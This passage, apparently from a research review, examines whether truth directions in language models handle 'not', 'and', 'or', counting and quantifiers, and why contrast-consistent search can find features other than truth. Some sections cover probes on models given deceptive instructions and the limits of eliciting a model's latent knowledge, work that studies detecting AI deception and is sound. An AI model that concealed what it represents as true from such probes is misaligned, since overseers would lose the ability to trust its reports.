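They looked for the cause mainly in Gemma 3-12B, starting with cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. In layers 8 to 11, information about the negation moves to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, it reaches the end of the prompt, where it shifts the activation in a similar direction whatever the question. Subtracting this average shift at around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

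After that, some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the support for "Madrid". Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Some individual neurons also promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote similar alternatives whatever the excluded answer is, so the model does not seem to select the replacement by first computing what to exclude. If the answer they usually promote is the one the question rules out, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

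A systematic "not" would reverse truth values, so it should exclude whatever answer the model takes to be true, and do so equally well however confident the model is. Yoon and colleagues instead found something closer to a push away from the original answer and towards a common one, and this push can be too weak to exclude the original.

When the model wrongly repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons changed the model's answer in 41% of the failures. Yoon and colleagues also designed a training method that requires a stronger correction when the model is more confident, and it greatly reduced repeated answers.

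Both studies describe negation as competing with a strong association. Zhou and colleagues weakened the association, while Yoon and colleagues strengthened the effect of negation, and each change corrected only some of the errors.

Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues disagree about how important suppression is, perhaps because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues looked for attention outputs that suppress the original concept. This method would not detect a head that just stops retrieving "Madrid", which is central to Yoon and colleagues' account. The prompts differ too, since many animals are amphibians but only one city is the capital of Spain.

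Neither study tested whether these mechanisms also produce the shared truth direction. A model could represent "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false and still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital. Researchers could test this by removing the effect of "not" from the activations for a complete statement, then applying a truth probe that normally works on both affirmative and negated statements. If the probe then scored the negated statement like its affirmative version, the process that changes the answer would probably also reverse the truth value. If the score stayed the same, the model would have at least two ways of handling "not", and researchers could infer little about one from evidence about the other.

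## Do truth directions extend to "and", "or", counting and quantifiers?

Many of the claims people would want to check are compound, such as "The tests pass and nobody has edited them". A model that handles "not" systematically may still handle "and" or "or" badly. Several studies have therefore tested whether probes trained on simple statements also work on compound ones, or on claims about how many items in a list have some property. The probes usually do better than chance, but most of the tests cannot distinguish a model that works out whether the whole statement is true from one that only registers which parts are true.

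### Why "and" and "or" demand less than "not"

A linear probe cannot compute the truth of a negated statement from separate features for the fact and for "not", so success on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements shows that the model has combined the two. Success on "and" and "or" statements is much weaker evidence that the model has combined their parts. Suppose a model's activations encode only the truth of each part, and a probe adds these up, scoring 2 if both parts are true, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. A cut-off of 1.5 classifies every "and" statement correctly, and a cut-off of 0.5 does the same for "or". AUROC is 1 in both cases, although the model has not represented the connective.

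### What a probe can score without using the connective

Bürger and colleagues built a set of "and" statements and a set of "or" statements for each of their six topics. The "and" statements have the form "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]". Following Marks and Tegmark, they drew the two parts independently and made each true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so that about half of the "and" statements are true.

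A probe that uses only the second part of each sentence is wrong when that part is true and the first is false. This happens with probability 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.207, so the probe is right 79.3% of the time.

For five topics, the "or" statements offer two answers about the same thing, such as the claim that the city of Korla is in either Azerbaijan or Russia. One part is true in half of these statements and neither is true in the other half, so the two parts are never both true. Bürger and colleagues joined two independent statements only for scientific facts, where each is true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%.

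The table gives the accuracy of three simple rules on these sets, assuming that the probe makes no mistakes about the parts.

| Rule | "And", six topics (%) | "Or", five topics (%) | "Or", facts (%) | Average of the 12 sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True if the second part is true | 79.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| True if both parts are true | 100 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 75.7 |
| True if at least one part is true | 58.6 | 100 | 100 | 79.3 |

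The last rule is the best single rule that depends only on which parts are true. No such rule can average more than 79.3% across the twelve sets.

In the first version of the paper, Bürger and colleagues trained classifiers on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on these new types. TTPD, their classifier based on the general truth direction t_G, averaged 75.1% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression and 69.7% for CCS. All three are below the 77.5% that a classifier would get by reading only the second part. The classifiers may still have used both parts, because ordinary mistakes, and possibly a poor cut-off for compound statements, would also have lowered their accuracy. But averages this low cannot show that the model combined the parts.

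Their AUROC results are more favourable. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements separated true from false compound statements well, and adding compound statements to the training data helped only slightly. When t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P were removed from the training activations, training on simple statements no longer transferred to compound ones, but including "and" statements in training restored transfer to both "and" and "or" statements. The model therefore has another feature that correlates with truth for both connectives. This feature could be the number of true parts, because true statements of either kind contain more true parts on average than false ones.

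### Is "or" harder than "and"?

Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on compound statements about the same facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was above 0.5 for both "and" and "or" on every topic. It was notably lower for "or" than for "and" on animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. Bao and colleagues think this may mean that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

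An AUROC above 0.5 is again very easy to reach. A probe that reads only the second part reaches 0.79 on these "and" statements and 0.75 on most of the "or" statements. The sampling also makes "and" slightly easier. About 17% of false "and" statements have two false parts, which makes them easy to tell from true ones, whereas true and false "or" statements on these three topics always differ by only one true part. A probe that counts true parts, with random noise whose standard deviation equals the contribution of one part, would have an AUROC of 0.79 for "and" and 0.76 for "or". A small gap between the two AUROCs is therefore not evidence about logic, though a large one would need another explanation.

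Other evidence shows that probes use both parts of statements joined by "and". Poulis and colleagues tested their probe for simple sums on sets of city statements, including one of pairs joined by "and". By the same reasoning as for the negated set, the probe must have scored at least 0.88 on these pairs. If the sampling was the same, using the second part alone would have given only 0.79. The truth direction also accounted for more of the variation in activations for joined statements (29%) than for simple ones (17%) at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tracking the number of true parts, rather than whether both are true, could explain both results.

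In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) report higher accuracies than Bürger and colleagues did. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct truthful, neutral or deceptive instructions for assessing statements with only "True" or "False", and read activations at the last token before the answer. They trained probes on affirmative and negated statements to predict the answer the instructions called for, which should be the correct one unless the model was told to deceive. They then tested the probes on the twelve sets of compound statements and two collections of more varied claims.

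With neutral instructions, TTPD reached 85.6% at layer 16 of the Llama model and 86.1% at layer 26 of the Gemma model. Logistic regression reached at most 76.2% in Llama and 78.2% in Gemma. At layer 12 of Llama, TTPD reached only 70%. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of a closely related model, so a later layer might have improved their results too.

If each set counts equally, a probe that averaged 85.6% over fourteen sets must have averaged at least 83.2% on the twelve compound ones, even if it made no mistakes on the other two. No single rule based on the parts can reach that accuracy, so either the connective changed the probe's score or each set had its own cut-off. Long and colleagues classified statements by the sign of their score along one direction. When Bürger and colleagues used that rule, they first subtracted each dataset's average, which gives each set a separate cut-off.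 If Long and colleagues did the same, a probe that only counts true parts could have reached 100% accuracy.

They also report how often the models' own answers were correct. The table gives the results with neutral instructions.

| Model | "And" (%) | "Or" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.6 | 89.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.9 | 82.0 |
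| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 55.2 |

Every model did worse on "or", and three were close to chance. A model that treated "or" as "and", answering "True" only when both parts were true, would get 51.4% of these "or" statements right. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored close to that, but a model that gave the same answer to every "or" statement would also get about 50%. Accuracy rose with model size in the Llama family, although Mistral-7B did much better than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

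In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did better on "or" than the model itself. The probe averaged 85.6% overall, so it must have scored at least 66% on the "or" sets, even if it was perfect on everything else. The model's answers scored 53%. The activations at layer 16 therefore contain information about these statements that the answers do not reflect. The model's only problem may be where it sets the cut-off between true and false. If "or" lowers the model's score for every statement equally, the model could answer "False" to most of them while still ranking the true ones above the false ones.

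### Searching without labels

The online post *CCS on compound sentences* tests whether CCS works as well on compound answers as on single ones. It uses TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several correct and incorrect answers, which the author joined with "and" or "or". One text in each contrast pair ended in "True" and the other in "False". The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-70B.

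| Test answers | CCS trained on single answers (%) | CCS trained on the same kind (%) | Probe with labels (%) | Random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 75.9 | 75.9 | 97.7 | 65.4 |
| Joined by "and" | 75.0 | 75.2 | 97.2 | 57.3 |
| Joined by "or" | 61.0 | 60.0 | 96.9 | 55.1 |

CCS did as well on "and" as on single answers, but on "or" it was barely better than a random direction. Results were less stable for Llama-2-70B, where CCS reached 74.8% on "and" after training on single answers but only 61.7% after training on "and".

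The author suspects that "or" did badly because "A or B" can mean either that at least one part is true or that exactly one is. This ambiguity could matter here, because both answers to a question may be correct. But it cannot explain the weaker results for "or" in most of the datasets that Bürger and colleagues built, where the two parts are never both true and so both meanings give the same truth value.

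The probes trained with labels reached 97% on "or", so the activations contained enough information to classify these answers. Again, counting the true parts would be enough to classify them. The score may be too high if different answers to the same question appeared in both the training and the test data, and the post gives no details of the split.

The author proposes extending the CCS loss to compound statements. For "and", the new term would be:

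[p(A and B) − p(A) p(B)]²

For "or", it would be:

[p(A or B) − p(A) − p(B) + p(A) p(B)]²

These terms are right when the probe is certain about both parts, but otherwise they assume that A and B are independent, which two answers to one question often are not. If A and B are paraphrases and each has a probability of 0.5, "A and B" should also get 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25. A safer condition is p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B), which holds whether or not A and B are independent. This is not enough on its own, because a probe can satisfy it by ignoring the connective and giving both compounds the average of p(A) and p(B). The loss would also have to penalise any "and" statement that scores higher than its less likely part.

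### Changing only the connective

A better test joins the same true and false statements with "and" in one sentence and "or" in another. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is false, while "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" is true. A probe that only counts true parts gives both sentences the same score. If the probe's score rises from the level of a false statement for "and" to that of a true one for "or", the connective must have caused the change.

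Mixed pairs alone are not quite enough, because every "or" statement among them is true and every "and" statement is false. A probe could succeed by giving all "or" statements a higher score than "and" statements. For example, it could count the true parts, add 1 if the sentence contains "or", and call the statement true if the total is above 1.5.

| Parts | Score with "and" | Score with "or" | Change in score | Change in truth |
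|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | 3 | +1 | none |
| One true | 1 | 2 | +1 | false to true |
| Neither true | 0 | 1 | +1 | none |

This probe classifies all six cases correctly even if the model has only separate features for the two parts and for "or". Accuracy therefore can't show whether the model represents the truth of the whole statement, even on a test that mixes both connectives. Researchers can check this by measuring how much the probe's score changes when "or" replaces "and". If the model represents the truth of the whole statement, the score should rise a lot when exactly one part is true and hardly at all otherwise. If it has only the separate features, the score will change by the same amount whichever parts are true. Researchers should compare scores before the function σ turns them into probabilities, because σ compresses high and low scores and could make equal changes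 look unequal.

None of the studies above reports this comparison. For most topics, the statements from Bürger and colleagues can't be used for it, because their "and" statements are about two cities or words and their "or" statements are about one. Their scientific facts would work, because the templates for the two connectives are nearly identical. The test would only require joining the same pairs of existing facts with each connective.

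The result would also matter for Burns and colleagues' proposal to use "and" to identify which CCS cluster contains the true statements. The proposal joins mixed pairs, each with one true and one false statement. A probe that only counts true parts would place the joined statements halfway between the clusters, so the cut-off would determine which cluster they were assigned to. Joining the pairs with "or" could serve as a check, but the weak results for "or" suggest relying more on "and".

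### Counting items in a list

Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," which is equivalent to an "and" statement because the list has only two cities. They also used lists of five cities, and lists of six with two counts to check, such as two cities in Germany and one in Greece. These claims used the same kind of facts about cities as their simple statements, so any extra difficulty should come from combining those facts.

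With two cities, probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated true from false claims almost perfectly, starting about as early in the network as they did for "and" statements. With five cities, a probe trained on five-city claims reached an AUROC of only 0.82, in later layers. A probe trained on two cities and tested on five reached 0.57, close to guessing. Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities, and found that performance dropped at three and fell very little after that.

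It is less clear how well probes trained on simple statements transfer to the two-city task. In their main discussion, Poulis and colleagues describe this task as an exception to the poor transfer, but when they summarise all four models, they include it among the tasks with consistently low transfer.

Counting in the longer lists tests something that "and" and "or" do not, because the stated number varies and the claim is true only if it equals the actual number. Suppose the activations contain separate features for the stated number k and the actual number m, and a probe computes am + bk + c. The scores of the two true cases, m = k = 1 and m = k = 2, add up to 3a + 3b + 2c. The scores of the two false cases, m = 1 with k = 2 and m = 2 with k = 1, have the same sum, so no cut-off can put both true cases above it and both false cases below. A linear probe cannot handle negation from separate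 features for the same reason. The AUROC of 0.82 is therefore some evidence that the model had begun to compare the two numbers, unless particular combinations of numbers were more common among true claims.

One explanation for the drop is that the model handles "exactly" in easy cases without a general rule. Another is that it has too little computation available before the last token. It has to recall where each city is, count the ones in the right country and compare the total with the stated number, all within 32 layers. If so, the model may have a general rule for "exactly" and still fail because it can't complete these steps in time.

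The arithmetic results support the second explanation. Truth directions for sums also weakened as the number of operations grew, although sums contain no logical words. A probe trained on expressions with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on expressions with three. The directions for longer lists and for arithmetic also stabilized less in later layers than those for simple facts, which would be expected if the model had not finished working out the answer. In the two Gemma models, asking whether a claim was correct improved transfer from the counting tasks to simple statements, so the two seem to partly share a truth direction.

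But most of the drop in performance came between two cities and three, rather than between three and five, which suggests that the number of facts isn't the main obstacle. Going from two to three also changed the task from checking that every city is in the country to comparing two numbers. Testing a list of two cities with the claim "Exactly 1 of the following cities is in France" would separate these effects. The list is as short as the one that worked, but a probe that adds up the parts cannot solve the task, because the claim is false both when neither city is in France and when both are.

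Another test would let the model write down each city's country before it reads the claim. If probes trained on simple statements then worked on lists of five, the problem was probably limited computation. If they still failed, the model would represent the truth of these claims in a different way, or not at all. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers, and they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so length itself could explain part of the drop.

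The two explanations have different consequences for eliciting latent knowledge. If a model has not computed whether a claim is true, a probe has no knowledge to find, and a score near the middle is correct. But the probe misses that knowledge if the model has computed the answer and represents it along another direction. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 shows that the activations contained at least some information that the probe trained on two cities missed.

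### "All", "some", "no" and "if"

Direct evidence on other quantifiers is thin, as none of these studies reports separate results for "all", "some" or "no". When a sentence lists its items, these words can be replaced with "and", "or" and negation. "All of these cities are in France" joins a claim about each city with "and", "some" joins the claims with "or", and "none" joins their negations with "and". The two-city counting task in effect tests "all", and probes passed it.

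Most quantified statements have no such list. A model cannot check "All birds can fly" bird by bird, so it may judge the statement by how strongly it associates birds with flying. The statement would then look true, even though penguins can't fly. Again, the informative test would change only the quantifier. "Some birds can fly" is true and "No birds can fly" is false, but the association is the same in all three statements. Some labels would be open to dispute. For example, "Some birds have feathers" is logically true but suggests to many readers that other birds have none.

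*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* has a "logical truth" category of about 1,200 statements, half of them false, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated and the researchers filtered by hand. One true statement is "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". Another is "99 < 100", whose false counterpart is "99 < 90". A third gives the contrapositive of "If P then Q" as "If not Q, then not P", and its false version gives it as "If Q then P".

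In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on logical truths had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from that category. They also transferred well to definitions, facts about the world, facts about fiction and ethical judgements, and probes trained on those categories transferred well to logical truths. But logical truths were the hardest category for a direction trained on all kinds of statement together, including deceptive ones. The first such direction classified 85% of logical statements correctly, compared with 100% on one of the deception tests.

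These items mostly test whether the model recognises principles of logic, many of which appear in textbooks. A model could have learned what a contrapositive is the same way it learned the capital of France. Good results therefore show that truth directions extend to statements about logic, but not that the model applies "if" or "and" systematically to whatever claims those words connect.

The study also suggests caution about comparing the angles between truth directions. Most researchers use ordinary cosine similarity, which treats all dimensions of the activations equally, even those in which activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

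similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the directions of two probes. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between kinds of statement, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two truth directions can therefore be almost perpendicular and still rank statements in much the same way, so testing a probe on "and" or "or" statements is more informative than measuring the angle between it and a probe trained on them.

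Conditionals raise a further problem because people disagree about when they are true. In the standard truth table, "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. "If Paris is in Italy, then it is in Asia" therefore counts as true, because Paris is not in Italy, but most people would call it false. A low probe score for this sentence would contradict the truth table but match ordinary usage, so it would be weak evidence about whether the model handles "if" systematically. Conditionals with a true first part avoid most of this disagreement, but they test only two of the table's four rows.

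## Would logical consistency pick out truth in a perfectly systematic model?

If a language model applied "not", "and" and "or" correctly to every claim it represented, its activations would contain a truth feature that reverses between a statement and its negation. CCS looks for this kind of feature. But it would find truth reliably only if few other features reversed in the same way, or if truth were the most prominent of those that did. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to do so, but Levinstein and Herrmann, and a group at Google DeepMind, argue that many do.

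### What consistency rules out

The consistency condition rules out the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, which has the same value on a statement and its negation. The general truth direction t_G has opposite values on them, so it satisfies the condition.

The table compares three linear probes on the four sentences about Paris. Each direction a probe uses adds 3 or −3 to a sentence's score before the function σ turns the score into a probability.

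| Direction used | "in France" | "not in France" | "in Italy" | "not in Italy" | Average CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_G | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| t_P | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| t_G and t_P equally | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

A probe that gives every statement the same score carries no information, yet it can reach a loss of 0.2. t_P has a higher loss than this, and so does the equal mixture, which training on affirmative statements alone can produce. CCS can therefore separate truth from the embedded claim without labels.

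### Any yes-or-no rule can satisfy the condition

The comparison above includes only two features. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider every possible one. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It need not have anything to do with the answer. For example, h could be 1 whenever the question has an even number of letters. Their first theorem states that some probe has a CCS loss of zero and answers every question according to h. The proof takes four steps:

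1. Let the probe score the "Yes" text h and the "No" text 1 − h.
2. The two scores sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero.
3. One of the two scores is 0, because h is either 0 or 1, so the confidence loss is zero.
4. The probe's averaged answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)], which equals h.

For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, and all of them reach the lowest possible loss. Only one gives the correct answer to every question. By contrast, only the labelled answers minimise a supervised loss on the training questions.

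Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. For any probe and any target rule, we can replace each of the probe's two scores s with 1 − s wherever its answer differs from the rule's. This reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. For example, scores of 0.95 and 0.10 become 0.05 and 0.90. The first pair sums to 1.05 and the second to 0.95, so both sums differ from 1 by 0.05.

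The original confidence loss would change here from 0.01 to 0.0025, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrical version, which takes the smallest of four numbers (the two scores and their distances from 1) and squares it. In the example, the smallest number is 0.05 both before and after the change, so the loss stays at 0.0025.

Neither proof depends on the language model, so both would still apply to a more systematic one. But the theorems only show that such probes exist. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a linear probe may be unable to express a given rule, and training may not find the rule even if the probe can express it. A model would gain little from representing whether a question has an even number of letters, let alone from combining that with the answer that follows.

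However, linear probes can fit the training questions in many ways. The original datasets typically provided 600 training pairs each, or 1,200 activations, and each activation in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers. If the activations are linearly independent, a linear probe can give them almost any scores. An arbitrary fit would fail on new questions, but CCS probes have worked on new questions and even new tasks, so training must usually find features that the model represents. The theorems don't establish which features it finds. Farquhar and colleagues say this depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and that nobody has a good argument that these favour truth.

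### Other people's beliefs are consistent too

Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion from the laws of probability. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one. The same holds if any other property replaces common belief. They add that checking all the standard axioms of probability would rule out some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

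This argument doesn't quite fit CCS, which applies one direction to both a claim and its negation. The logical opposite of "it is true and commonly believed that bats are blind" is not "it is true and commonly believed that bats are not blind". Bats can see, so if most people think they are blind, both statements are false. The table shows what happens when a probe detects each property perfectly.

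| Property | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are not blind" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four properties assign 1 to "Paris is in France" and 0 to its negation, so CCS can reject the two mixed properties only if the training pairs include misconceptions. It cannot reject common belief if the public has a settled opinion on each question. It also cannot reject the opinions of any person or group with definite and consistent views.

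Farquhar and colleagues note that a model trained on internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A perfectly systematic model would apply "not" correctly within each viewpoint, so every viewpoint would meet CCS's consistency condition exactly. A more systematic model could therefore give CCS more wrong features to choose from.

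### What the search finds when something else stands out

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. They used T5-11B, with and without fine-tuning to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. They compared these with the top principal component of the differences within pairs, and with k-means, a standard clustering method.

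In one experiment, the contrast pairs asked whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods (CCS, the principal component and k-means) fell from a high level to 50% on the reviews. The principal component, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the right answer stood out more than the added word in Chinchilla's activations, and the principal component and k-means still found it. This fits the view that these methods find whatever is most prominent.

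A more realistic version of the experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

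These probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs. Her verdict and the final answer each use the word "positive" or "negative", and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words match.

Another experiment avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The prompt gave examples in which she identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the right answer, as did all the methods on the instruction-tuned model. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model representing someone else's view, but the effect appeared with only one method on one model.

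Changing the wording of a natural prompt also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate. If the probes had found a stable record of the model's latent knowledge, this instruction should have made little difference.

CCS and the principal component gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little. But the principal component, like CCS, favours features that reverse between the two statements in a pair, so the two methods should agree whether or not the condition contributes much.

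In *Discussion* (2023), a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with aligning AI systems. They were about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. Later work gives some reason for caution about the second estimate. In 2025, Anthropic described an unsupervised algorithm for eliciting skills from pretrained models that was competitive with training on human labels for TruthfulQA and for checking maths solutions. However, that algorithm trains a model instead of searching its activations for a direction, as CCS does, and good results on questions people can label do not show how it would perform on questions they can't.

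### How a word in both texts can reverse

The result with "Banana" is puzzling because both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so a probe that detected the word would score them equally and have a very high loss. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests, as an explanation, that the model may also represent a combination of the word and the answer, such as their exclusive-or.

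Suppose a feature m is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Within every pair, m is 1 for one text and −1 for the other, so it meets the consistency condition. If each word appears in half the prompts, m also averages zero over the "positive" texts, so the usual normalisation does not remove it.

Laurito and colleagues remove it by dividing the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" pairs, m is 1 for every "positive" text in it and −1 for every "negative" text. Subtracting the average of each of these two groups then reduces m to zero. The difference between true and false texts remains, because "positive" is the right answer for only some of the reviews in the cluster.

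To form the clusters, they average the two activations in each pair. A feature with opposite values in the two texts cancels out of this average, so the clusters should depend on the extra word but not on which answer is right. The table gives accuracy on the reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 |
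| Random words | Principal component | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68 | 69 |

A probe trained with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation therefore recovered much of what the distractions had hidden, though less reliably for the opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found the problem less severe than Farquhar and colleagues had. Few CCS probes for Mistral-7B tracked Alice's stated opinion, and her unstated opinion about companies had no effect in the three models they tested.

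The repair relies on the assumption that the averages contain no information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues say needs more study. The two-direction formula suggests how this assumption could fail. For the pair about France, the average of t_G + t_P and −t_G + t_P is t_P, and for the pair about Italy it is −t_P. If t_P is prominent, clustering will sort the pairs by whether the embedded claim is true. Every affirmative sentence in a cluster would then have the same truth value, and normalising the cluster would remove t_G along with the distractions. The accuracies in the table show that this did not happen on a large scale with film reviews, but pairs made with "not" would be a harder test.

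Cluster normalisation also made almost no difference to the effect of wording. On a set of true and false claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor, and normalisation changed neither figure by more than a point. The probe trained with labels scored 81% with both prompts. The prompt therefore affected how easily a search without labels could find information about truth, but not how much of it a linear probe could find. Laurito and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

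### Testing a claim against its negation

With pairs that end in "Yes" and "No", CCS does not check whether a probe treats a claim and its negation as opposites. The comparison of harmful and harmless claims by Sadiekh and colleagues, called Polarity-Aware CCS, does. It leaves the training of the probe unchanged and adds two measures of how coherent the scores are. Let a and b be the scores of the harmless claim followed by "Yes" and "No", and c and d those of the harmful claim. Then:

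polar consistency = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b)

contradiction index = ac + bd

Accepting a claim should be equivalent to rejecting its opposite, so a should equal d and b should equal c. Polar consistency is zero when these equalities hold and negative when "Yes" and "No" imply opposite preferences between the two claims. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. The table gives made-up examples.

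| Probe | a | b | c | d | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the harmless claim | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Accepts the harmful claim | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Almost ignores "not" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Scores everything low | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

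The measures can detect a probe that ignores "not". But a probe that gives every claim a low score does even better on them than a good probe, so the measures are informative only for probes that also separate the two kinds of claim accurately. A probe that accepts all the harmful claims gets the same values as one that rejects them all, because the two are equally coherent.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, CCS separated harmful from harmless claims with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. In the more accurate layers of the larger models, the median polar consistency was 0.055 and the median contradiction index was 0.41. A perfectly coherent probe with scores of about 0.7 and 0.3 would have a similar contradiction index,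 so even these probes distinguished the claims only moderately.

One of the datasets contains 625 pairs of claims that differ only by "not". The word appears in 53% of the harmful claims and 48% of the harmless ones, so detecting it barely helps to tell them apart. In the larger models, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed polar consistency by an average of 0.27 and the contradiction index by an average of 0.32. Rephrasing the claims changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The accurate probes must therefore have relied on how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

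This is good evidence that the larger models combine negation with content, but not that the probes found truth, because harmfulness reverses in these pairs just as truth does. Requiring all four scores to agree would eliminate features that depend on wording, but not features that reflect a consistent attitude to the claims themselves.

### Would more logic help?

"And" and "or" add further conditions that a truth feature must meet. For two unrelated claims, A and B, and the combined claim "A and B", the negation condition alone allows all eight ways of labeling the three claims true or false. Only four remain if "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B are both true.

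This is why "and" can settle which of the two clusters is true. But the four remaining combinations are the four possible assignments of truth values to A and B, and logic can't determine which is correct. For 100 unrelated claims, 2¹⁰⁰ combinations remain however many compound sentences we add, because the truth values of the parts fix those of every compound.

When claims have related meanings, fewer ways of labelling them true or false are consistent. For example, if "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe" are both true, "Paris is in Europe" must be true too. But consistent claims can still be mostly false, as in a carefully plotted novel.

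More logical conditions are still useful in practice, because a search only has to choose between features that a model represents. The extra conditions would eliminate random words and other accidents of the data. Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of simulated people to remain, since these would meet any new logical condition too. Burns suggests that the surviving features may be few enough to list, so that researchers could identify the model's own beliefs among them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because language models represent so many features.

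A few labels could narrow down even a long list of consistent viewpoints. If 1,000 remained and each labelled claim eliminated half of those left, ten labels would leave about one. But if what the model represents as true matches what its evaluators would conclude on every claim that people can label correctly, labels cannot separate the two.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that one text in each pair must be true. They argue that a model may not have learned enough to support either a statement or its negation, in which case the statement counts as neither true nor false for that model.

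Whether this breaks the consistency condition depends on what the scores measure. If they are probabilities, a model with no information about the answer can give each text 0.5, and only the confidence loss is high. But if a score measures how much support a claim has, both texts could score 0.1, and the consistency loss would be 0.64. In either case, confident scores such as 0.95 and 0.05 would lower the CCS loss, so training favors them over the honest scores.

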